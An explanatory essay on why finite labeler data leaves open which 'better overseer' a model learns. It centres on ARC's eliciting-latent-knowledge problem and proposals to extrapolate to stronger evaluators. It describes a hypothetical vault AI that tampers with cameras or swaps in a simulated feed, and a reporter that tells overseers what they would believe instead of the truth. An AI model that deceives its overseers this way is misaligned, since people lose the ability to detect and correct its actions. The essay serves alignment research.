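# Why finite labeler data does not determine which "better overseer" a model extrapolates

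## What it means to extrapolate from labelers to a better overseer

Developers of language models need verdicts on far more answers than people have time to read, so they collect human verdicts on a sample and train a second model to predict them. They use the predictions to rank answers or to train other systems. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. When answers are too long or too technical for anyone available to check, a developer might want the model to predict what a more careful or better-informed judge would say. No such judge has labeled any answers, so the model must extrapolate from the people it learned from. Many possible judges would agree with every verdict those people gave but disagree with each other about the answers nobody could check, so the labels alone don't determine which judge the model ends up predicting.

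Suppose three labelers approve or reject written answers to medical questions. (The labelers here are people, but a labeler can also be a model standing in for a person.) The first spends a minute on each answer and catches wrong drug names. The second spends ten minutes, uses a search engine, and catches claims that a standard reference contradicts. The third is a physician who spends an afternoon and catches misread studies. A model reads each answer along with the labeler's number (1, 2 or 3) and learns to predict that labeler's verdict. The developer then shows the model an answer based on a new analysis of raw trial data, which none of the three could check, and asks for the verdict of a much better judge. That judge is the extrapolated overseer, and it exists only as whatever the model computes when asked for its verdict.

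Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, set up a closely similar arrangement that varied thinking time instead of skill. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on rough numerical estimates (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) and the truth of political claims. For the estimates, each person gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it over the next 60 seconds and again over a further 180. The researchers tested how well several algorithms could predict slow judgments from a mixture of fast, medium and slow ones. On the estimates, the best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always answering 50%. The researchers were disappointed with the dataset, partly because slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones by a smaller margin than they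 had hoped.

Evans and colleagues tested their algorithms only on judgments from the slowest tier, which the training data also contained, so the test did not show what the algorithms would have predicted for a person with a week to spare. They note that the professional fact-checkers' rulings on the political claims could have served as an additional, especially slow tier, but they did not try this.

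One comparison bears on the gap between labelers and truth. A program with access to the correct answers predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence. Its error in predicting slow judgments on the estimates was 0.216, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%. Much of that error is a penalty for overconfidence, since people hedge. Toning down the program's predictions to match how people usually respond to true and false statements reduced the error to 0.111. Even so, learning to match labelers is a different task from learning to get the answer right.

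### Strict and faithful are different things

An overseer can err in two directions. A false acceptance is approval of a bad answer, and a false rejection is rejection of a good one. A strict overseer makes few false acceptances; a lenient one makes many, so it is easily satisfied. A faithful overseer gives the verdict the labelers would reach if they knew the relevant facts and made no mistakes. "Good" and "bad" take their meaning from that same verdict, which ties the standard to the labelers: if the three of them care about a considerate tone, so does the faithful overseer. (If they would still disagree with all the facts in hand, there is more than one faithful overseer. The example assumes that they would agree.)

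Strictness alone does not make an overseer safe. Suppose there are 100 answers that none of the three labelers can judge, and 60 of them are good.

| Overseer | False acceptances | False rejections | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unfamiliar | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Rejects everything unfamiliar | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Faithful | 0 | 0 | 100 |

An overseer that rejects everything unfamiliar is as strict as possible, but it is wrong more often than the most lenient overseer. An overseer must be strict to be faithful, but strictness alone is not enough.

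Rejecting the unfamiliar has some merit. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from one of the organizations behind the 2018 study, argues that a system should recognize unfamiliar situations and act conservatively, for instance by asking a human for guidance or taking an action known to be safe. This is good advice when a human can help. In the medical example no human can, and rejecting everything unfamiliar gives the developer no way to find the 60 good answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much is lost without them.

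### Counting the overseers that fit

Now suppose there are ten kinds of flaw that none of the three labelers has ever noticed. The developer trained only on answers the labelers could check, so no answer with any of these flaws received a label. An overseer could accept or reject each kind, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible overseers, all of which fit every label. One rejects all ten kinds, one accepts all ten, and 252 accept five and reject five. The number ten is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many kinds of flaw go unnoticed.

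Adding ten kinds of sound but unfamiliar answer raises the number of possible overseers to 2^20 = 1,048,576. Of these, 1,024 reject every flaw, but only one of those also approves every sound answer.

Underdetermination means that several rules fit all the data but disagree on new cases. Machine learning researchers usually call it underspecification, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes to measure it by the number of ways to fit the data that yield different predictions outside it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that answers questions about what is happening in a room under camera surveillance. One rule the model could follow is to report what it represents as true, and another is to report what a human would believe after seeing the same video. The two rules give the same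 answer whenever the human gets it right, so they earn the same training score, and Christiano and colleagues find it unclear which one training would produce.

They also point out that if the human ever makes a mistake, the rule that copies the mistake scores higher. So it is generous to assume that no flawed answer slipped into the training set. If the three labelers had approved a few such answers, a model that applied one rule to all judges would have scored higher by accepting the flaw.

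### Too few labels, and labels that never reach the hard cases

A flaw can go unnoticed for two quite different reasons, and only one of them yields to more of the same data.

The first is bad luck in a small sample. Say the physician would catch a certain dosing error if she saw it, and one answer in a thousand contains it. With 100 labeled answers there is a 90% chance that the error never comes up. With 10,000 the chance is below one in 20,000. Learning theory has general results of this shape. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give one that holds with probability 1 − δ:

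R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here h is the learned rule, R̂(h) is its error rate on the training labels, R(h) is its expected error rate on new cases, n is the number of labels, and K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes h (in a code whose programs mark their own end). For a rule of 1,000 bits and δ = 1%, the square root is about 0.19 at 10,000 labels and 0.019 at a million, so a hundred times the data narrows the possible gap between the two error rates by a factor of ten.

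But the "new cases" in that formula come from the same source as the training labels. If the three people could check all the labeled answers, the bound covers further answers that they could check. It does not apply to the analysis of raw trial data. A flaw that appears in none of the checkable answers will go unseen, however many labels the developer buys.

The usual tests don't reveal this either. They check the model on labeled answers set aside at random. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes models that did equally well on such held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which are examples chosen to probe one particular behavior. The models differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and the problem appeared in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing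 and prediction from health records. The paper attributes the failure to a "lack of positivity", a term from causal inference meaning that some combinations of features that matter have no chance of appearing in the data. The stress tests worked because somebody knew the right answers, but nobody knows the right answers to medical questions that are beyond all three labelers.

More data helps determine which rule a model learns only if the candidate rules give different answers on it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a developer who wants a truthful model and marks its answers right or wrong. When the question is what happens if you break a mirror, the developer marks "seven years of bad luck" wrong, and marks it right to say that nothing happens and anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The same goes for stepping on a crack. The model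 might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to give the line about superstition in reply to every question. A thousand more questions about superstitions would not separate these two rules, but one question about sticking a fork in an electrical socket would, because the line about superstition is false there. Other rules would still fit the data, such as "say what the top-voted answer on Quora would say".

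Better labelers help in the same way. If the developer hires a statistician who can recognize three of the ten flaws, the number of overseers that fit the labels falls from 1,024 to 128. Christiano and colleagues work through several such improvements, including a labeler who staged the deception herself and so knows what happened, and labelers whose AI assistants help them understand more. Each improvement extends the range of cases with correct labels, but for each one they also describe a case beyond the new range where the two rules again give different answers.

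### Why the count predicts nothing bad by itself

All learning from data is underdetermined in this way, including learning that works, so underdetermination alone does not imply that the faithful overseer has about one chance in a thousand.

The conclusion would require every overseer to be equally likely, which is the assumption behind the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. According to Goldblum and colleagues, one of these theorems states that every learner scores 50% on unseen cases, averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels. Similarly, if each of the ten kinds of flaw is as likely to deserve approval as rejection, independently of everything else, any method gets five of the ten right on average. The same argument would imply that no model can recognize a cat in a new photograph. Models can do this because labels in the world are not random and because training favors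 some of the rules that fit the data over others.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. Evans and colleagues built one in by hand when they made one of their algorithms move a person's probability along a straight line from the fast tier to the medium to the slow. If someone went from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7, that algorithm would predict 0.8 for a fourth tier. An algorithm without the restriction could match the same three numbers and predict any probability for the fourth. In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture and the training procedure, and it is harder to identify. D'Amour and colleagues' results with random seeds suggest that the outcome also depends partly on chance.

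The inductive bias that comes up most often is a preference for simple rules. Simplicity here means short description length, the number of bits needed to specify a rule given what the model already represents. If the model already represents whether a set of trial data supports a conclusion, "reject conclusions that the data do not support" is a short rule. Otherwise, the rule has to spell out a fair amount of statistics. If the model cannot work out whether the data support the conclusion, no inductive bias will produce a faithful overseer. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post on ARC's problem, argues that many different reasoners could answer every question that humans can answer, and that a model with no other source of knowledge may fail on harder questions because it lacks the ability, regardless of its objective.

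Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that neural networks are biased toward simplicity. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences generated by short expressions, and larger versions did so more strongly. Language models with random weights had the same bias. Image-recognition networks learned the correct labels for tables of airline delays and advertising clicks more readily than random labels, even though such tables look nothing like images. This bias explains much of why learning succeeds on ordinary tasks, but its existence does not show that the simplest overseer is a faithful one.

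A toy calculation shows how much a preference for simplicity narrows the choice of overseer. Give each overseer a weight of 2^−K, where K is its description length. Suppose that "reject every flaw" and "accept whatever the physician would miss" each take 2 bits beyond what all the overseers share, while any mixed list takes 12, 2 to signal that a list follows and 10 to write it out. Then each of the two short rules gets about a third of the total weight, and the 1,022 mixed lists split the remaining third. The faithful overseer and the most lenient one each rise from a share of less than one in a thousand under equal weights to about one in three. If either rule were 3 bits shorter than the other, it would have eight times the weight. Which of the two is favored therefore depends on which is shorter for a real model, and that is disputed.

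### Where the question is practical

The most common case is a reward model, which developers train on human ratings and then use to train a language model. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the basic approach as training a system on how much people like the actions it proposes. This approach is sound if the people know everything relevant that the model knows, but it may fail when they don't. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk, lists some of the fuzzy judgments involved, such as whether a statement is true or whether anyone was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent. For now, developers can mostly pay people to answer such questions, but the speaker expects that to stop being enough.

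Developers also prompt language models to grade answers as a careful expert would. This is the same as the medical example, except that the training records are out of sight. The model has been trained on many human judgments, and its grade is an extrapolation from them to a judge better than most of the people who wrote them.

Leniency does more harm in these uses than an average error rate suggests, because the developer is searching for answers that the overseer approves. If one answer in a hundred has a flaw that the overseer accepts, a batch of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer. If the flaw also makes the answer look better, a developer who picks the top-rated answer will tend to pick the flawed one. This risk motivates attempts to get a better overseer on purpose. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to train on a sequence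 of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the model continues the sequence towards the truth.

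## ARC's proposal to train on a sequence of better evaluators

The proposal addresses a puzzle that ARC published in December 2021. Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a camera, other sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, a model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions that score best.

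But people can judge only what the camera shows. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake scores as well as a plan that stops the thief. The owner could install more cameras, but would then be competing with the system meant to guard the diamond, and Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on the owner winning. They observe that the predictor must represent the swap in some form, since otherwise it could not have predicted the footage. So they want to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call the problem of getting truthful answers this way eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

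### The direct translator and the human simulator

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it tries is crude enough for people to spot, and they label what happened. The developer then hopes the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does something people can't understand.

To examine that hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each model the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Fixing some variables (here, the footage and the actions) determines probabilities for the rest. The people's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

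The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's variables. It searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, checks which value of the people's variables covers that point, and answers with that value. The human simulator runs the people's reasoning on the footage and the actions, and gives the answer a person would reach. It ignores nearly everything else in the predictor's net. These are the two rules from the previous section's camera example, and they disagree only when people get it wrong. If the thief leaves a perfect fake, the human simulator answers that the diamond is on its pedestal.

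As an overseer of the vault, the human simulator is therefore lenient about exactly the plans that a search for good-looking footage is liable to find. The direct translator answers accurately as long as the predictor's model of the world is correct. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is this tidy, but reply that it would be odd for a training method to work on messy systems and fail on a simple one. They suspect that messiness makes honest reporting harder.

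### Better labels, and the simulator that still fits them

If someone who knew about the fake provided the labels, the human simulator would get some of them wrong. Christiano and colleagues look for such labels through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail.

The builder first proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who sees the actions and the footage thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore contradicts the label, while the direct translator matches it.

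Unfortunately, so does a reporter that simulates an observer patient enough to check all hundred vulnerabilities every time. The operator found number 9 using ordinary human concepts, so a thorough enough search through human concepts will find it too. A perfect search would take too much computation, but the breaker needs only a good one. In training, such a reporter errs only where the operator has fooled the predictor itself, and the direct translator errs there too. The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI exploits something for which people have no concept. As an example, Christiano and colleagues suggest a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

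People could learn that fact with help. AI assistants could run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results, and the operator could then stage attacks that no unaided person would have invented. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep such assistants honest, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that one of them works. The labels then rule out a simulation of an observer who is merely patient, but not a simulation of a person who has learned everything the assistants could teach.

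That person may not understand everything the predictor represents, because people learn by steps they can follow, while training adjusts a network towards whatever predicts well. For some kinds of knowledge, training may cost much less. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might cost far less to train than a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that costs only a little more than training an unsafe system, which limits what the assistants can do. In its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC says it expects that people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or AI assistance, but not within that budget.

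The builder's last idea replaces scientific research with a computer search for the change to the people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. The people then adopt that change. This might close the gap in knowledge, but the best net for predicting footage might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted such a net would make excellent predictions but would not know how to label the question.

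The reporter that remains after the first two improvements makes the best inferences it can in the best model of the world that people can understand. It is much stricter than the original human simulator. It reports all hundred vulnerabilities and whatever physics the assistants managed to teach, but it does not report any theft that depends on something outside that model.

### From H(1) to H(N), and on to H(K)

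The contest ran in January and February 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. In its account of the results, ARC groups several submissions under the heading "Extrapolate to better evaluators". In these submissions, contestants tried to use the improvement from one labeler to the next, whereas the builder in the game had relied on the best labeler available.

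ARC writes H(n) for the nth overseer in a sequence. The overseers might be people who deliberate more and more carefully, or people with more and more time for scientific inquiry. ARC grants the proposal a generous assumption, that the sequence converges on correct judgments for large enough n. The developer trains on data from H(1) to H(N) and hopes that the model generalizes to the truth, or at least to H(K) for some very large K. (ARC likens the idea to one in an essay called *Turning reflection up to 11*. In some submissions the overseers formed a lattice and not a line, which ARC thinks makes no difference to its objection.)

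The objection is that the model might learn H(M) for some M greater than N. H(M) is better than every labeler in the data, but it may not be nearly good enough.

Suppose, for example, that every possible theft has a difficulty score, and that H(n) detects thefts of difficulty up to n and mistakes anything harder for a safe diamond. The developer has ten evaluators and uses each one only on thefts it can detect, so every label is correct. H(10) fits all the labels, but so do H(11), H(37) and the direct translator. If a theft has difficulty 50, a model that has learned H(37) will report that the diamond is safe. In the cases that worry ARC, simulating H(M) is also simpler and faster than translating directly, so nothing in training favors the direct translator.

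### Telling the model whose label it is

ARC also considers a fix in which the developer attaches the number n to each label from H(n) and arranges the data so that a simulation of H(M) would predict the earlier evaluators poorly. This requires keeping the earlier evaluators' mistakes in the data.

If each of the ten evaluators in the example judges one theft of each difficulty from 1 to 10, they produce 100 tagged labels. Of these, 45 are wrong, because H(1) misses nine thefts, H(2) misses eight, and so on. A model that ignores the tag and always simulates H(37) would disagree with all 45. To match them, the model has to learn how the verdict depends on n, and the developer can then ask for the verdict at a very large n.

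| What the model learns | Labels matched, out of 100 | Verdict on a theft of difficulty 50 at tag 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation, ignoring the tag | 55 | Stolen |
| H(37), ignoring the tag | 55 | Safe |
| "Stolen" if the difficulty is no greater than the tag | 100 | Stolen |
| The same, but treating any tag above 10 as a 10 | 100 | Safe |

Direct translation does as badly as H(37) because it gives the true answer when the training label records H(3)'s mistaken belief. So the repair no longer rewards true answers and depends on the model continuing the sequence in the right way. Two of the rules in the table match every label but give different answers about the theft.

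ARC thinks the simplest way for a model to fit such data is probably to model the process that produced them. That process never produces a label from H(1,000), so a model of it either has no sensible prediction for that tag or treats the tag as an accident. The medical example in the previous section has the same weakness. If only three people ever labeled answers and a record carries the number 7, the most likely explanation may be a badly written 1. A developer who asks for labeler 7 would then get the verdict of labeler 1, who spends a minute on each answer and gives the most lenient verdict in the data. ARC argues only that this seems likely and ran no experiment to test it.

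A number has no meaning outside the dataset, so describing the imagined evaluator in words might help. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggested training an AI to predict what a benevolent person would say, given a certain amount of information and a certain capacity to process it. A developer could then ask about a person with far more of both, and the discussion went as high as an IQ of 1400. Someone replied that all the understanding such tricks could ever extract can be pictured as a single Bayes net. The predictor came from a different process and may still represent facts missing from that net. By assumption, no training example could distinguish a model that reasons within the net from a direct translator.

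This casts doubt on the assumption that ARC granted. If the sequence of evaluators levels off short of the truth, a model could extrapolate it perfectly and still be lenient. ARC does not claim that the sequence must level off. It describes the strongest human simulator as simulating an open-ended process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train another. ARC says such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly, but showing either would take a new argument.

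### The exchange about H_1 to H_100

Another discussion under the contest announcement began with what its author called a ["stupid proposal"](#).

The proposal is to train the reporter first with H_1, an evaluator who is easy to fool. If the reporter turned out to be simulating H_1, the developer would punish it severely and repeat the process with a slightly stronger H_2, and so on up to H_100, who has human ability. A model that generalizes well might learn never to deceive anyone. This might work because the punishment comes before the model has any experience of strong evaluators, so it has had no chance to learn to simulate them.

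The commenter then gave a concrete example. Each training case has verdicts from H_1 and H_100, but the model sees only H_1's. H_100 is always right, and the developer picks cases so that H_1 is wrong in 10% of them. The model gains 1 point for agreeing with H_1 when H_1 is right, gains 10 points for correcting H_1 when H_1 is wrong, and loses 1,000 points for any wrong answer. On average, the model would lose 99.1 points per case by copying H_1 and gain 1.9 by always answering correctly. The commenter accepted that simulating H_100 would also gain 1.9, but asked how the model could learn to simulate an evaluator whose verdicts it never sees.

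One reply was that the model never sees how to translate the predictor's net into the human one either. It would have to learn either ability without direct instruction, so the result depends on which one training finds more easily. The reply compared training to drawing programs at random from a barrel, throwing back any that makes a mistake, and keeping the first that makes none, even if it simulates H_100.

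Another commenter, who had often thought about this kind of approach without finding a version that worked under ARC's rules, guessed how the training would go. A model that has learned to imitate H_1 and is then punished for failing to match H_2 will probably learn to imitate H_2, and then H_3. After a few rounds it might "look ahead" and jump to something like H_5, then to H_10 once H_5 has failed against H_6. It would do better still to learn a rule that never fails again. Reporting the truth is one such rule, but imitating H_100 is another, and the discussion had assumed that H_100 was easier to learn. Nobody in the exchange tested the guess, but it does give a plausible route to H(M), because a model that gains by anticipating the next evaluator gets practice at anticipating evaluators.

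The original commenter agreed that this was a problem and proposed making it uncertain which evaluator the model should simulate. The developer could grade some answers incorrectly at random, or compare each answer with a randomly chosen H_n. Alternatively, the developer could replace the ladder with 100 experts in different subjects and have a random committee of 50 grade each case. There are about 10^29 such committees, too many to simulate one by one. The commenter conceded that none of these methods was foolproof in the worst case, but could imagine a proof that the model would be exponentially unlikely to learn to simulate all 100 experts together.

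Random grading cannot separate two reporters that give the same answers, because both receive the same grade on every case, however noisy the grades are. It could help only by changing which reporter is easier to learn. Simulating the committees would also take less work than their number suggests. If a committee reports a theft whenever any member detects it, a simulator needs 100 models of experts and one rule for combining them. What the committees catch still depends on the experts. Half the committees would miss a theft that only one of the 100 experts would detect, about one in eight would miss a theft that three would detect, and all of them would miss a theft that none would detect.

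The same commenter thought it would be better to show the human labelers a sharper camera feed than the reporter receives, so that the reporter lacks the information it needs to simulate them. ARC discusses similar proposals to hide parts of the input in its results post. It worries that the reporter could still be a modified simulator, which accounts for its own uncertainty and gives the answer the labelers most likely gave.

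### Asking for more labels

A developer who doesn't want to rely on extrapolation could have the model find cases where the rules that fit its data disagree, then get labels for those cases. This would often work. For example, if the owner doesn't know whether the diamond is a fake, one inspection by a jeweler would rule out every evaluator that the fake would have fooled.

Training on a sequence of better evaluators works only where some available labeler can settle the case, and ARC defines its hard cases so that none can. Some depend on facts that people could not grasp within the budget, so labelers give no answer. In others, the AI has disconnected the camera and machinery from the world and substituted a convincing simulation, so the tampering leaves nothing to find. A labeler who investigates using that equipment will confidently give the wrong answer. This is worse than no answer,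 because a label of "safe" on a real theft counts against the direct translator and in favor of H(37).

Requesting more labels also requires detecting which cases need them. Suppose the developer trains several reporters and requests a label whenever they disagree. If each reporter has learned some H(M) with M between 11 and 49, they all classify a theft of difficulty 50 as safe, so the developer doesn't request a label. ARC makes the same point about training many reporters and looking for agreement, which it says can help only if at least one of them is already a direct translator.

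Sometimes a developer can get the next evaluator by waiting. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones, each of which the developer can check soon after the model gives it. This works provided that the developer keeps control of the reward signal until the last step. Waiting does not help with the simulated camera feed in ARC's example, because nothing that happens later exposes it.

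Other researchers try to manage without a stronger judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other respondents' answers. Training with rewards from a 0.135-billion-parameter model restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost to malicious fine-tuning. Language models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. So a weak evaluator can provide a useful signal if the developer uses it well. But the method may not be able to separate H(M) from the truth, because respondents who had all learned H(M) would predict one another very well.

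### How much a counterexample proves

ARC's breaker wins by describing one possible situation, however unlikely, in which a training method fails. In that situation, the model must understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer, and represent the correct answer internally. Christiano and colleagues choose this standard because a method that works on AI of human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also find it quicker to work through simplified examples than to wait for experiments.

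ARC's worst-case standard identifies possible failures without estimating how likely they are. ARC says in the contest announcement that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor already understands the situation. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum discussions, Holden Karnofsky asks Christiano how valuable the various training methods are outside the worst case. Christiano replies that ARC's approach is not well equipped to answer most of Karnofsky's questions, and that without the worst-case standard he would turn to messier reasoning based more on experiments. He also thinks that in practice it would help to train many reporters by different methods and see whether any reports tampering.

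The H(M) counterexample shows that training on better and better evaluators can produce a lenient overseer, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen, or whether the model is more likely to learn H(37), H(1,000) or the truth. That depends on the model's inductive bias, which the proposal does not control.

In 2022, ARC told contestants that better data alone probably could not solve the problem, and that the training objective would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a similar research program, which would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and might include a tool for checking whether the model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". The original ELK report included simpler options, such as penalizing a reporter for its complexity and for the computation it uses.

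## Whether simplicity or speed favors a strict or a lenient overseer

A penalty of this kind is added to the quantity that training minimizes. In Christiano and colleagues' sample code, that quantity is the reporter's error on the labeled questions plus a constant times the penalty. Two reporters that answer every labeled question equally well have the same error, so training should settle on the one with the lower penalty. The designer therefore looks for something that the human simulator needs and the direct translator doesn't, and penalizes it.

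### Why translation looks shorter, and when it isn't

Penalizing complexity might favor a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge over one that simulates a person. The simulator must contain the person's whole model of the world, including how each part depends on the others, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept among the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing complexity with familiar tools such as weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero. They also suggest training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator then needs to find only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model.

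The simulator's length depends on the human model, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. But the translator gets longer as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts. For example, a short translator can work out how many people are in a room from a predictor that tracks solid objects. A predictor that tracks molecules needs a longer translator, and atoms or fields would add further layers. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they find the inner workings of existing networks complicated enough that translation may already be long.

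They make the point more precisely with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbors. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects with simple behavior, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator stores how the objects behave, so its length grows only slowly as the objects get larger. Suppose the description of their behavior takes 2,000 bits and there are five kinds of object, each an irregular pattern in a box of s cells. The translator needs about 5s bits, so it is longer than the simulator once the boxes exceed 400 cells, or 20 by 20.

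So the penalty helps the direct translator when the predictor is small or thinks much as people do, and can favor the lenient human simulator when the predictor is large and thinks very differently. But it helps the translator in the first case only if the simulator has to describe people from scratch. Description length counts only what the model doesn't already represent, and a predictor that forecasts human behavior already represents a good deal about how people reason. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained jointly with such a predictor would almost inevitably reuse this knowledge. They set the possibility aside because, even if reuse were blocked, the reporter could still learn its own model of humans. A language model that judges answers, though, would ordinarily reuse what it already represents, since it has read an enormous amount of what people write about each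 other's work. That makes the original reason for expecting translation to be shorter much weaker.

### What wrong labels cost

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. When some are wrong, a second cost enters, and it grows with the number of labels. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule p, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels:

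total cost = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

L(p) is the length of the rule p in bits, and p(y | x) is the probability that the rule gives to the actual label y of case x. The second term is zero for a rule that gives every actual label probability 1.

As an illustration, suppose that 5% of the verdicts in the medical example are wrong. One rule is "the truth, plus 5% noise". It gives probability 0.95 to the correct verdict and 0.05 to the other, so it costs on average

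−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits per label.

That comes to 286 bits over 1,000 labels and 28,600 over 100,000. A rule that reproduces the labelers' errors exactly adds no bits per label, so it has the lower total if it is longer than the first rule by less than those amounts. If describing the labelers' blind spots takes 5,000 extra bits, this second rule has the higher total at 1,000 labels and the lower total at 100,000, and the two rules tie at about 17,500.

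The advantage exists only if the errors follow a pattern. If the labelers occasionally press the wrong button at random, a rule can reproduce the errors only by listing them, and the list takes as many bits as it saves. A partial pattern still saves some bits. For example, all the errors might fall in the tenth of answers that cite an unfamiliar kind of study, where the labelers are right half the time. A rule that includes this pattern needs one bit for each of those answers and none for the rest, or 0.1 bits per label on average. Over 100,000 labels it saves 18,600 bits, which is more than enough to describe which studies confuse people.

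The resulting overseer repeats the labelers' errors. It is lenient if they approved flawed answers that looked good, and too harsh if they rejected sound answers because the reasoning was unfamiliar. Leniency seems more likely, because labelers miss hidden flaws more easily than they imagine flaws that aren't there.

With clean labels, this pressure disappears. If two rules both predict every label perfectly, each rule's total is just L(p), so a million more labels of the same kind would not change which total is smaller.

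Marty and colleagues tested whether networks behave like this. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5, using images that each contained three clues: the digit's shape, its color, and a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. Color was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermark came from a bank of random patterns and showed which of several sources an image belonged to. Knowing the source improved predictions, but a network had to memorize the patterns to identify it. The researchers estimated the length of each rule from how much data a network needed to learn it, then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch from one clue to another.

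In one version, networks relied on color when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. In another, they relied on shape at first and switched to the watermark as the data grew. Across configurations, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks shifted gradually where the theory predicted a jump.

An overseer that models the labelers' blind spots resembles the watermark rule in that it is longer than "the truth, plus noise" but fits the recorded labels better. The experiment suggests that buying more labels of the same quality could move a model away from the truth and towards copying the labelers. However, it used small, randomly initialized networks and clues designed to be easy to separate. Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to make such switches happen earlier, because a pretrained model already contains part of what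 a complex rule needs.

A developer can reduce the pressure by making fewer mistakes. At one wrong label in a thousand, the budget for copying errors over 100,000 labels falls from 28,600 bits to about 1,140. Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing an answer only when people judge it clearly worse than an alternative, so that harmless quirks in how people answer no longer count. They suggest having an AI critic point out possible errors in a label, and letting people abstain when it raises a doubt they can't settle. They add that if only a handful of labels tip training towards the human simulator, the developer may be able to find them by measuring each label's influence, then check or discard them. Christiano and colleagues consider imperfect data more tractable than inductive bias, and note that a bias towards honest reporting would tolerate some errors.

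### Four rules for the medical example

The vault pits one translator against one simulator, but a judge of medical answers could follow many rules. Take the three labelers again, and consider four rules that a model might learn from them. The columns of the table are four answers, all well written:

- A names the wrong drug, and the labelers reject it.
- B misreads a study, but the physician overlooks this and approves it.
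- C analyzes raw trial data that none of the three can check. The developer secretly altered a number in it and so labels it "reject".
- D is a similar analysis that nobody altered. A larger trial later confirms it, and the developer labels it "accept".

| Rule | A: reject | B: accept (a mistake) | C: reject | D: accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if sound | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Accept if no labeler would object | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
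| Accept if polished | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Reject unless a labeler has checked and approved it | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

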